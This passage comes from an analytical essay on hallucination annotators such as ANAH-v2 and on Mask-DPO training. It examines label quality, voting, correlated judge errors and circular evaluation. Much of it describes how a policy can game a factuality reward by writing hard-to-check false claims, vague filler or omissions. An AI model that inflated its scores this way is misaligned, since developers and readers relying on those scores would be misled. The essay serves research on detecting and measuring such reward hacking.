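| Contradictory | 181 | 27% | 50% |
| Unverifiable | about 465 | 20% | 32% |
| No Fact | 28 | 64% | 61% |

The generative annotator misses 22% of the sentences it should flag, and the classifier misses 37%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier defaulting more often to No Hallucination, the largest category in the training data. Both designs miss Contradictory sentences more often than Unverifiable ones, although a contradiction is the more serious fault. The newer annotator is more accurate overall, but Gu and colleagues don't break its errors down this way.

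Neither ANAH paper reports how often two people working separately give the same sentence the same label, so nobody knows how close 89.55% is to the best possible score. Undergraduates corrected the labels, experienced annotators reviewed them and language-processing specialists made the final check. The team redid the samples that failed, after 85% had passed, until they all passed. This process catches careless work, but it doesn't measure how much of the task is a matter of judgement.

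Wrong or ambiguous test labels can change which annotator looks best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) ranked ten fact-checking models before and after correcting a test set and removing its ambiguous examples. Four models with similar scores changed places. On a separate set of ambiguous examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat OpenAI's o1, a much more capable reasoning model. ANAH-v2's 2.6-point lead over GPT-4 could easily come from wrong or ambiguous labels. The study also found that MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking, did much worse than larger models on examples that need complex reasoning. ANAH-v2 is also small and fine-tuned, so it may have the same weakness.

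### Labels that began as GPT-4's

People changed about 13% of the labels that GPT-4 drafted for the ANAH dataset, so they weren't approving every draft automatically. But Gu and colleagues say that people tended to leave the drafts unchanged, and use this to explain why the reference passages GPT-4 picks overlap much more with the final ones than those picked by their own annotator (86.3 against 69.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording).

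GPT-4's 86.97% is therefore its agreement with edited copies of its own drafts, and probably overstates its accuracy. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft will fix a label that is obviously wrong but is more likely to accept one that looks plausible, so the errors left in the training data are mostly ones that a person reading quickly would miss.

Gu and colleagues tried to remove GPT-4's advantage with a second test, in which another model judged whether the source document supports the extracted passages. Their annotator scored 86.4 and GPT-4 84.4. But the judge was InternLM2-7B-Chat and the annotator is a fine-tuned InternLM2-7B, so the two may make some of the same errors.

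Ji and colleagues print three cases in which people overruled GPT-4, and in none of them is the human label clearly better:

- An answer lists three components of how people perceive the risk of crime. GPT-4 labelled it No Fact, which is wrong. The reviewer chose No Hallucination and cited a passage about gossip and media coverage, which supports one detail of the answer and doesn't mention the three components.
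- An answer about the psychoanalyst Karen Horney adds that people who respond to anxiety with aggression may "struggle with feelings of insecurity". GPT-4 labelled this Unverifiable. The reviewer chose No Hallucination, although the cited passage describes the aggression and says nothing about insecurity.
- An answer says that epilepsy and migraines can cause hallucinations. GPT-4 passed it. The reviewer chose Unverifiable and deleted the migraines, because the passage doesn't list them. Migraines can in fact cause visual hallucinations, so the reviewer followed the rule and flagged a claim that is probably true.

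Ji and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they are harder than most. Even so, the reviewers read the rule loosely in the second case and strictly in the third. Training an annotator on both doesn't show it which reading to apply.

### What the document leaves out

Some errors come from the evidence and others from how the annotator reads it. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a modular fact-checking system, sorts mistakes this way. Its most common retrieval failure is finding a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. In other cases, the evidence is too thin or the claim too vague to decide. The verifier can also mistake a contradiction for support even when it has the right evidence.

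Some of these errors lower the reward, and others can raise it. The policy loses credit for true sentences when the page is wrong or incomplete. If the annotator misreads a good page, it may accept a false sentence, and the policy then gets credit for it.

The ANAH data could contain both kinds. To save money, Ji and colleagues showed GPT-4 only part of each document, a window chosen by a search tool that was about 400 tokens long for English sentences and 540 for Chinese ones. When the search failed and left a sentence Unverifiable, they made the window six times longer and tried again, and people handled whatever remained. A supporting passage outside the window could still have gone unnoticed.

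The annotator depends heavily on that evidence. When Ji and colleagues withheld the document, the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter annotator fell from about 81% to about 60%. Labelling every one of the same sentences No Hallucination would have scored 57%. An annotator given an irrelevant document is probably not much more accurate than one given none.

The documents come from Wikipedia, Baidu Baike (a Chinese online encyclopedia) and Encyclopedia Britannica. Ji and colleagues chose texts that developers widely use for pretraining, so that the tested models would already have seen the facts. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests that includes ANAH-v2, lists exposure to the test material as a possible limitation. A model that does well on these subjects may do worse on subjects that fewer people have written about, where the annotator's document would also contain less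 information.

Language is another possible source of bias. According to the ANAH-v2 annotator, all 13 models that Gu and colleagues tested hallucinate more in Chinese than in English, although a few individual topics go the other way. In the seed data, GPT-3.5 also hallucinated more in Chinese when given the document, in 24% of its sentences compared with 9% in English. The models may write worse answers in Chinese, the Chinese documents may cover less of what they write, or the annotator may wrongly flag more Chinese sentences. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right. The annotator's high score on HalluQA is some evidence that it handles Chinese well, but that benchmark has different questions. A better test would be to have people relabel a sample in each language and count the true sentences the annotator flagged.

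A bias like this may matter less for training than for measurement. GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same question, so if the annotator is ten points too harsh on every Chinese answer, the ten points cancel out. The bias would matter if the policy could avoid it, for instance by answering Chinese questions in English. In general, the policy can only learn from an error that affects some answers to a question more than others.

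### What voting removes

People checked only a small part of the ANAH-v2 data. Gu and colleagues produced the rest by self-training, in which the annotator labels new data and then trains on its own labels. The process has three stages:

1. They trained a first annotator on 12,188 sentences from the human-checked ANAH data.
2. They collected answers to the same questions from 13 more models, each working with and without the reference document. The first annotator labelled these answers, and the old and new labels together trained a second annotator.
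3. They added new topics and questions, collected answers from the models again, and had the second annotator label them. All the data together trained the final annotator.

Each new label comes from the 32-run vote. Its reference passage comes from one of the runs that gave the winning label, and is the passage most similar to those from the other runs that gave it. Humans checked about 1.5% of the final 822,520 labels.

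| Stage | Sentences in the data | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, vote of 32 | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,188 | 81.67% | 84.85% | 79.85% | 91.74% |
| 2 | 209,241 | 85.15% | 88.18% | 81.24% | 92.63% |
| 3 | 822,520 | 88.03% | 89.55% | 81.54% | 94.44% |

Each part of the procedure contributes to final accuracy, which fell to 88.18% when Gu and colleagues trained on labels from a single pass instead of a vote, to 86.52% when they continued training on the new data alone, and to 86.36% when the first annotator labelled everything. These drops amount to between 9 and 21 of the 660 sentences in the test set. Self-training added 4.7 points on the ANAH test set, whose labels come from the same process as the seed data, but only 1.7 points on HaluEval and 2.7 on HalluQA.

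Voting helps when the annotator usually labels a sentence correctly. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and each run has an 80% chance of choosing the right one for a certain sentence. The majority of 32 runs is then right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the annotator tends to mislabel a sentence, and each run has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right about 0.5% of the time. If 85% of sentences are of the first kind and 15% of the second, voting raises overall accuracy from 72.5% to about 85%, but it also raises the error rate on the second kind from 70% to about 99.5%.

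The next annotator trains on those labels. The vote leaves it almost no correct examples of the difficult sentences, while a single run would have included some. Retraining can still correct some shared errors, because a model may learn a general pattern from the good labels that overrides the bad ones. The rise in accuracy from stage to stage suggests that this happens. But the loop adds no new human judgement, so an error that fits a consistent pattern can survive all three stages.

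The gain from voting also shrinks, from 3.2 points at the first stage to 1.5 at the last. A single pass of the final annotator is wrong on 12.0% of the test sentences and a vote of 32 is wrong on 10.4%, so nearly nine-tenths of the errors remain after voting. Some of these are probably mistakes in the test labels, but in the rest the annotator gives the same wrong label in most of its runs.

### Stable rankings and moving levels

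Gu and colleagues offer another reason to trust the annotator. They used the annotators from all three stages to measure how often the 13 models hallucinate, and found that the models' order stayed broadly the same. Without a reference document, the top three and bottom three models are the same at every stage, and the rank correlation between the first and last stages is about 0.95. Mistral's 8x7B model moves the most, dropping from fourth place to seventh.

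The rates themselves move much more:

| Hallucination rate without a document | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 74.8% | 75.8% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 33.7% | 33.4% | 47.2% |

We can conclude that the final annotator is stricter and that the order survived the change only if all three annotators rated the same answers. Gu and colleagues never say whether they did, and their figures suggest they didn't. The results for each model are divided into eight groups by language and type of topic. Between the second and third stages, DeepSeek-67B's rate fell in six groups, stayed the same in one and rose by 1.3 points in the other, yet its overall rate rose by almost 14 points. This can happen only if the groups' weights change, so a larger share of the answers in the third stage must have come from the groups with high rates, which for this model are the Chinese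 ones.

For English questions about things, as opposed to people, events or places, the rates from the second and third stages are, by contrast, identical for all 13 models to two decimal places. Two annotators labelling those answers separately would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the figures were probably copied from one table to the other.

Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence of accuracy. Each annotator learned from the previous one's labels, so they are likely to agree even where they are wrong. The models also differ by up to 40 points, and with gaps that wide an annotator can make many errors and still rank them correctly. Ranking answers for a reward is harder, because the answers all come from one policy responding to one question and often differ by a single sentence.

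### How training finds the errors

Suppose an annotator passes 95% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, whatever the false ones are about. If a share $t$ of the policy's sentences is true, the share that passes is

$$0.95\,t + 0.20\,(1 - t) = 0.20 + 0.75\,t$$

When half the sentences are true, the annotator passes 57.5% of all sentences. The score contains many errors, but if the policy keeps making factual claims, it can raise the score only by getting more of them right.

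Now suppose the annotator passes 10% of ordinary false sentences and 60% of those that are hard to check, such as a minor detail that the document almost confirms. If four in five of the policy's false sentences are ordinary, the annotator still passes 20% of them overall, and the score is still 57.5%. But the policy can now also raise its score by making more of its false sentences hard to check.

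| The policy's sentences | True | False, ordinary | False, hard to check | Share that passes | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| More of them true | 68% | 22% | 10% | 72.8% | 88.4% |
| Different false ones | 50% | 10% | 40% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Fewer true ones | 40% | 0% | 60% | 74.0% | 62.0% |

In the third row, the score rises by 15 points while the share of true sentences stays at half. A developer who saw only the score couldn't distinguish this from the real improvement in the second row. In the last row, the answers have become less accurate but get the highest score.

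In the last column, the annotator's accuracy falls from 87.5% to 72.5%, even though the annotator hasn't changed, because the policy now writes more of the sentences the annotator gets wrong. Accuracy measured before training therefore applies to text that the policy may soon stop producing.

The rates in this example are invented, but their averages are realistic. The older ANAH annotator that writes out its labels passed 91% of supported sentences and 22% of the sentences it should have flagged. The published errors don't show how unevenly that 22% is spread within each label, which determines how much a policy can gain.

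The shift in the third row needs no intention on the policy's part. Take a policy that answers each question with one sentence. It knows the answer to half the questions. For the other half it invents something, and one invention in five is hard to check. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, an answer's probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the hard-to-check inventions gain on the ordinary ones by a factor of

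$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.2}\right) \approx 12.2$$

On those questions, the odds of a hard-to-check invention relative to an ordinary one rise from 1:4 to about 12:4, so hard-to-check inventions make up 75% of all inventions instead of 20%. Across all questions, 50% of answers are now true, 12% are ordinary inventions and 38% are hard-to-check inventions, which nearly matches the third row.

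The same training makes the policy more accurate on questions it sometimes answers correctly, because it multiplies the probability of a true sentence by 5.8 relative to a hard-to-check false one and by 70 relative to an ordinary false one. Most of the harm occurs on questions the policy never answers correctly. If it sometimes responds to those with "I don't know", and the annotator doesn't mark that as an error, training will favour that response over either kind of false sentence.

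Using the 32-run vote for the reward could make the problem worse. If a hard-to-check sentence has a 60% chance of passing a single run, it has about an 84% chance of passing the majority vote. An ordinary false sentence with a 10% chance of passing a single run would almost never pass the vote. Voting would therefore make the annotator more accurate on the original answers, but it would also widen the gap in pass rates that the policy can exploit.

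### Reward models that guess

A reward model is most likely to be wrong where its knowledge is limited. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a reward model scores such cases. They call a question unfamiliar if the model tends to get it wrong before fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model a default response for unfamiliar cases. It can't tell these cases apart by their content, so it reduces its training loss by giving all of them the same "blind guess":

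$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, the best blind guess is the share of correct answers among the unfamiliar training examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They trained two versions of a reward model on data in which half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version's data and all wrong in the second's. As the test questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards scoring every answer as correct and the second towards scoring every answer as wrong, regardless of which answers were correct.

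They then tried it on longer answers, which were short biographies and plot summaries of books and films. The policy and the reward models all started from Llama-2 7B. A reward model split each answer into single claims and judged each one from memory, without a document. A correct claim earned 2 points and an incorrect one lost 3, so making a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

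The two reward models differed only in their training answers. The standard one learned from 10,000 answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that can state correct facts Llama-2 hasn't learned. From these answers, a reward model built on Llama-2 learns that unfamiliar details are often true. The conservative one learned from 10,000 answers by Llama-2. Llama-2 is usually wrong when it writes about something it hasn't learned, so this reward model learns that unfamiliar details are usually false. *FActScore* supplied the correct labels for both.

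| Share of facts that are true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

As the subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model gave scores far above the correct ones, but the conservative model didn't. The two trained policies stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward stated far fewer false ones. *FActScore* also did the final scoring, so any consistent error it makes affects both the training and the test.

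Overestimates do more harm because they can lead training to reward claims that are probably false. Suppose an unfamiliar claim has a 30% chance of being true. Its correct expected value is 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5 points, so the policy should leave it out. A reward model that puts the chance at 80% gives it +1 point, and training encourages more claims like it. If the reward model puts the chance too low, the policy stops making some true claims, which gives the reader less information but adds no falsehoods.

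The conservative reward makes answers less specific. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the ordinary model named a town, two characters and two actresses, and got some of these details wrong. The policy with the conservative reward wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

An annotator with a reference document has less need to guess, but its training data can teach it a similar shortcut. In the ANAH seed data, GPT-3.5 wrote with access to the document and an early InternLM model wrote without it. Hallucinations appear in 9% of GPT-3.5's English sentences and 57% of InternLM's. If each model had written half the sentences, an annotator that flagged all of InternLM's and none of GPT-3.5's would be right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for one that never flagged anything. If an annotator learned this shortcut, a policy trained on its verdicts could earn more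 reward by sounding like GPT-3.5.

Some evidence suggests that the annotators don't rely much on this shortcut. Ji and colleagues took 100 labelled sentences from answers by two other models, Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B, and checked their 7-billion-parameter annotator by hand. Its accuracy was about 77%, compared with 80% on the usual test set. Gu and colleagues also added answers from 13 models, each writing with and without the document, so knowing which model wrote an answer reveals less about the label in the newer data. But having the document still makes a large difference to the hallucination rate, so an encyclopedic tone may remain a useful clue.

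### How little biased data it takes

A shortcut doesn't have to be common in the training data to affect a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was marked as better. After training, they evaluated each reward model on 200 pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted answer about half the time.

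| Biased pairs added | Prefers the answer with a list | Prefers the answer with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest amount tested, about 100 pairs, created a clear preference for lists. Removing the formatted examples didn't fully prevent a preference for bold text, and the smaller dataset that remained produced weaker reward models. Training two scores, one for quality and one that absorbs the effect of formatting, worked better. With the unfiltered data, this lowered the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5%, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models.

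These reward models rated the overall quality of answers, so formatting could easily affect their ratings. It should have less effect on an annotator that compares a sentence with a document. Zhang and colleagues also found weaker format bias in a dataset whose labels came from separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. But the finding that a few examples can create a bias if they all point the same way still applies. If the accuracies on the test set also hold for the self-training data, the 822,520 ANAH-v2 labels contain roughly 100,000 errors, while 0.7% of the labels is fewer than 6,000. Sentence labels and preference pairs aren't directly comparable, but a small part of the annotator's errors could be enough to create a bias if those errors had some feature in common.

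Zhang and colleagues then used a biased reward model to train policies. Offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, made formatted answers more common. Iterative DPO, which repeats the training on fresh answers, and PPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, made them even more common with the same number of training prompts. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO was already about as biased as offline DPO on 60,000, and the bias kept growing as the policy produced new answers for the reward model to score.

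## When is a measured gain in factuality circular?

After a policy has been trained on an annotator's labels, the easiest way to measure its progress is to run the same annotator on its new answers. The score will almost certainly rise, because the policy was trained to raise it. The measurement is circular to the extent that the test counts the annotator's errors as successes, which can happen even with a different evaluator.

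The formula for the best policy with a KL penalty can be used to work out how much this matters. Let $r^*$ be the real accuracy of an answer, $R = r^* + e_R$ the annotator's score and $T = r^* + e_T$ the score in the test, where $e_R$ and $e_T$ are errors that have nothing to do with the real accuracy. If training shifts the policy only a little, the average test score rises by about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(T, R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\big[\,\text{Var}(r^*) + \text{Cov}(e_T, e_R)\,\big]$$

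The variance and covariance are taken over the answers that the starting model might give to one question. The first term is the real gain, and the second is a spurious gain that depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

Suppose the real accuracy and the annotator's error each have variance 1. An evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the annotator's then measures a gain of $1/\beta$, all of it real. The annotator itself measures $2/\beta$, half of it illusory. An evaluator whose errors are as large as the annotator's and have a correlation of 0.6 with them measures $1.6/\beta$, more than a third of it illusory. A crude evaluator with unrelated errors is therefore better for measuring the real gain than a precise one that shares the annotator's mistakes, though it needs more answers to give a stable figure.

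### Related models make related mistakes

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

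The leakage score is the difference between a student's win rate when its own teacher judges and its average win rate across both teachers, divided by that average. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. The table gives results for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
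|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source is a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage isn't universal. Between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was about zero even when the teachers themselves judged.

One of the experiments resembles annotator training more closely. The large models only ranked pairs of answers that the policy had written, and the policy was trained on the rankings with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%. Leakage was also lower on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones, than on open-ended ones. Both results suggest that a factuality annotator causes less leakage than the 23.6% figure implies. But ranking only two answers per prompt selects for a judge's quirks much more weakly than picking the best and worst of 32, as a developer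 might.

Li and colleagues found that judges did no better than about chance at recognising their own student models' answers, so a judge that can't recognise a text may still be biased. In a later test on the GPT and Gemini pair, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of this leakage therefore depends on style, which should matter less to an annotator that compares sentences with a document.

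Language models also share factual mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where the models agree because they are right.

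Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. After controlling for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 points more often than other pairs on Helm. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points. Company and architecture mattered more on the larger leaderboard, at 6.6 and 7.6 points, but more accurate models had more similar errors there too. A developer who replaces one strong judge with another may therefore still miss many of the same errors.

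These blind spots can change an evaluation's result. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

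To test whether this was more than family loyalty, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each judge was to each model:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

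The judges in that experiment worked from memory. A source document gives annotators better evidence, but it doesn't make them independent of each other. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave language models news articles with summaries and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on 73%.

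The models that Gehrmann tested matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases. If two judges each match it 72% of the time and agree with each other 89% of the time, both must differ from it on about 22% of summaries. If their errors were independent, both would differ from it on only about 8%. Some of these shared differences are probably mistakes by the human raters, who often disagreed. Even so, a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

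A panel of models doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

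However, the overlap in models' errors is far from total. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one question, and 36 did so on six more.

### Shared documents and familiar questions

Two unrelated models that check claims against the same encyclopedia page will each reject a true claim the page omits and accept an error it contains. If the policy has learned which facts encyclopedias tend to include, a second evaluator that relies on Wikipedia will reward the same habit. There seem to be no direct measurements of this effect. Gehrmann's comparison suggests the effect has a limit, since the human raters also worked from the same articles and still disagreed on a quarter of the summaries.

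The annotator may also have trained on the test questions. Developers normally keep these questions out of the policy's training data, which prevents the policy from memorising answers. But the policy can still learn a way of writing that the annotator passes, and carry it over to new questions. If the annotator trained on the subjects in the test, its labels there are probably better than on subjects it has never seen. But where it learned a mistake from an earlier version's labels, it is likely to repeat that mistake in the test.

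Two evaluators can differ in model, documents and training data and still give a policy the same incentive. *FActScore* and the ANAH-v2 hallucination rate both ignore omissions, so a policy that improves on both may only have learned to say less.

### How Mask-DPO trains on the labels

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these overlaps. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labels from the ANAH-v2 annotator, and Gu is also the first author of *ANAH-v2*.

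The policy wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, and the annotator labelled every sentence. For each question, the answer with the highest share of hallucination-free sentences became the preferred answer in a preference pair, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO would treat each answer as wholly preferred or rejected, but Mask-DPO excludes from the loss any flagged sentence in the preferred answer and any sentence that passed in the rejected one.

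Let $a_i = 0$ if the annotator passes sentence $s_i$ and $a_i = 1$ if it flags it. Let $d(s_i)$ be the log ratio from the DPO loss, computed for one sentence given the question and the sentences before it. The masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,M_w - M_l\,]\big)\big], \qquad M_w = \sum_{i \in y_w,\; a_i = 0} d(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j \in y_l,\; a_j = 1} d(s_j)$$

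An appendix to *Mask-DPO* states that No Fact counts as hallucination-free, as it does in *ANAH-v2*. A sentence's label therefore has these effects:

| Label | In the preferred answer | In the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No Hallucination | Training raises its probability | No direct effect |
| No Fact | Training raises its probability | No direct effect |
| Contradictory or Unverifiable | No direct effect | Training lowers its probability |

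No term in the Mask-DPO loss lowers the probability of a No Fact sentence. Suppose both answers in a pair end with "I hope this helps". In ordinary DPO, the sentence contributes to both sides of the comparison, and the two effects roughly cancel. In Mask-DPO, only the copy in the preferred answer counts, so training makes the sentence more likely. The choice of pairs strengthens this effect, because an answer with more No Fact sentences is more likely to be preferred.

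Mask-DPO treats false sentences that the annotator passes by mistake as if they were true. Ordinary DPO lowers their probability whenever they appear in a rejected answer, whereas Mask-DPO only raises it. True sentences that the annotator wrongly flags can only lose probability under Mask-DPO. The mask removes the noise that comes from judging whole answers, so the policy follows the sentence labels, including the wrong ones, more closely.

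These are only the direct effects. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes a factual sentence more likely, it makes a polite remark that could have taken its place less likely. No Fact sentences are also rare in ordinary answers. The loss therefore allows a drift towards sentences that state no facts but doesn't guarantee one. Counting No Fact and No Hallucination sentences separately before and after training would show whether the drift happened, but *Mask-DPO* merges the two labels in every result it reports.

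### What the two evaluators measured

Gu and colleagues tested the policy on 177 further ANAH-v2 questions, whose topics were absent from its training set, and on 183 requests for biographies. To guard against reward hacking, they scored the answers to the ANAH questions with both the annotator and *FActScore*. They scored the biographies with *FActScore* alone because the annotator had not been trained on that task.

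They also compared two other ways of training the same model: ordinary DPO on the ANAH-v2 labels, and FactTune, Tian and colleagues' method, which ranks answers by *FActScore*. The annotator's counts in the table are totals for the test set, while the *FActScore* counts appear to be averages per answer.

| | Before training | FactTune | Ordinary DPO on ANAH-v2 labels | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
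| **ANAH questions, annotator** | | | | |
| Sentences passed | 461 | 657 | 446.6 | 547.6 |
| Sentences flagged | 476 | 499 | 206.0 | 161.4 |
| Score | 49.19% | 56.83% | 68.44% | 77.53% |
| **ANAH questions, *FActScore*** | | | | |
| Supported claims | 5.95 | 7.45 | 5.71 | 5.90 |
| Unsupported claims | 21.29 | 23.08 | 18.98 | 18.59 |
| Score | 19.43% | 22.67% | 23.43% | 25.56% |
| **Biographies, *FActScore*** | | | | |
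| Supported claims | 16.83 | 15.93 | Not reported | 12.16 |
| Unsupported claims | 31.57 | 23.97 | Not reported | 15.24 |
| Score | 30.29% | 37.97% | Not reported | 39.39% |

On the ANAH questions, Mask-DPO gained 28.3 points according to the annotator and 6.1 according to *FActScore*. That difference alone isn't evidence of gaming, because the annotator's score counts sentences and *FActScore* counts single claims. Suppose a sentence contains five claims and passes only if all five are right. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, the sentence passes 59% of the time. At 95% per claim, it passes 77% of the time, so a five-point gain in claim accuracy produces an 18-point gain in sentence accuracy.

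The counts are harder to explain this way. After training, the annotator passed 87 more sentences, but *FActScore* found no more supported claims per answer. A harmless explanation is that the policy may have learned to leave out wrong claims. A sentence with four right claims and one wrong one would then start to pass without gaining any right claims. Unsupported claims did fall, by 2.7 per answer. But the counts would look much the same if the policy had replaced specific errors with sentences with little content.

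The two evaluators also differ in how much they mark as wrong. After training, the annotator flagged 0.9 sentences per answer, while *FActScore* found 18.6 unsupported claims. Since the answers averaged about six claims per sentence, most of the unsupported claims must be in sentences that the annotator passed. The difference in units can't explain this gap, because a checker that fails a sentence for any unsupported claim should flag a larger share of the text than one that counts claims separately.

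The annotator may be passing many unsupported claims, or *FActScore* may be rejecting true ones because its source doesn't cover these subjects. *Mask-DPO* doesn't specify which knowledge source *FActScore* used for the ANAH questions, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. In either case, one of the two evaluators is a poor measure of accuracy on this test set.

The biographies are better evidence of a real gain, because the annotator took no part in scoring them and the policy hadn't trained on them. On average, each biography lost 21.0 claims, of which 4.7 were supported and 16.3 were not. If the policy had dropped claims at random, about 7.3 of the 21.0 would have been supported. It therefore dropped fewer supported claims than chance would predict, but a policy that stopped earlier might do as well if the claims at the start of its biographies are the most likely to be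 supported.

The reader still gets 28% fewer correct facts. Losing 4.7 correct claims to avoid 16.3 unsupported ones is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does at least 0.29 times as much harm as a correct one does good. By that standard, most readers would accept the trade. FactTune removed 7.6 unsupported claims and lost only 0.9 correct ones, but it had the advantage of training on the metric used to score it.

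### One answer before and after

*Mask-DPO* prints one pair of answers in full, to the question "What is a hei-tiki?" The reference document describes a Māori neck pendant in the form of a human fetus, usually made of green stone, normally worn by women as a fertility symbol, and prized by collectors.

Before training, the policy's answer included the name of the stone, the fact that women wore the pendant and a mention of the collectors. The trained policy's answer contains none of these supported details. It describes the purpose of the hei-tiki as not well documented, although the document gives one, and it mentions Māori history and cultural heritage in three places. It also has two sentences of a kind that the earlier answer did not contain. One introduces its list as some key facts, and the other ends the answer with the hope that the reader now understands what a hei-tiki is. The annotator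 would very likely label both sentences No Fact.

Gu and colleagues present the pair as an example of fewer hallucinations, and the trained policy did drop several details that the document doesn't support. A single example can't show how common the change is. The totals give some evidence against padding on a large scale, since the number of claims *FActScore* found per sentence rose from about 5.1 before training to 6.1 after it. Courtesies contain no claims, so writing many more of them should have lowered that number. But remarks about rich cultural heritage do contain claims, so the figure doesn't rule out vagueness.

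The sentence totals behind this comparison are also unstable. When Gu and colleagues sampled the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8, which makes sampling slightly less random, the trained policy wrote 952 sentences on the test instead of 709 but scored nearly the same.

They checked the quality of the writing by measuring how predictable the answers were to GPT-2. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 44.2 to 34.9, and they interpret this as a sign that quality didn't suffer. But stock phrases are also predictable, so perplexity could also fall if the answers became more generic.

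### The case that the policy did not game the annotator

Gu and colleagues conclude that the annotator "has not been overly and seriously hacked". Their first argument is that the annotator and *FActScore* both rank Mask-DPO highest on the ANAH questions. This agreement is evidence that the policy didn't gain only by exploiting the annotator's quirks, because *FActScore* wouldn't reward most of those. It is weaker evidence against gains from omission or safe generalities, which *FActScore* also rewards.

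Gu and colleagues' second argument is more ingenious. FactTune trained on *FActScore* rankings, so it should have an advantage when tested with *FActScore*, but it scored only 22.67%, while ordinary DPO on ANAH-v2 labels scored 23.43%. If training on the annotator's labels had taught the policy little beyond how to score well with the annotator, it shouldn't have beaten FactTune on *FActScore*. Gu and colleagues say that this rules out reward hacking.

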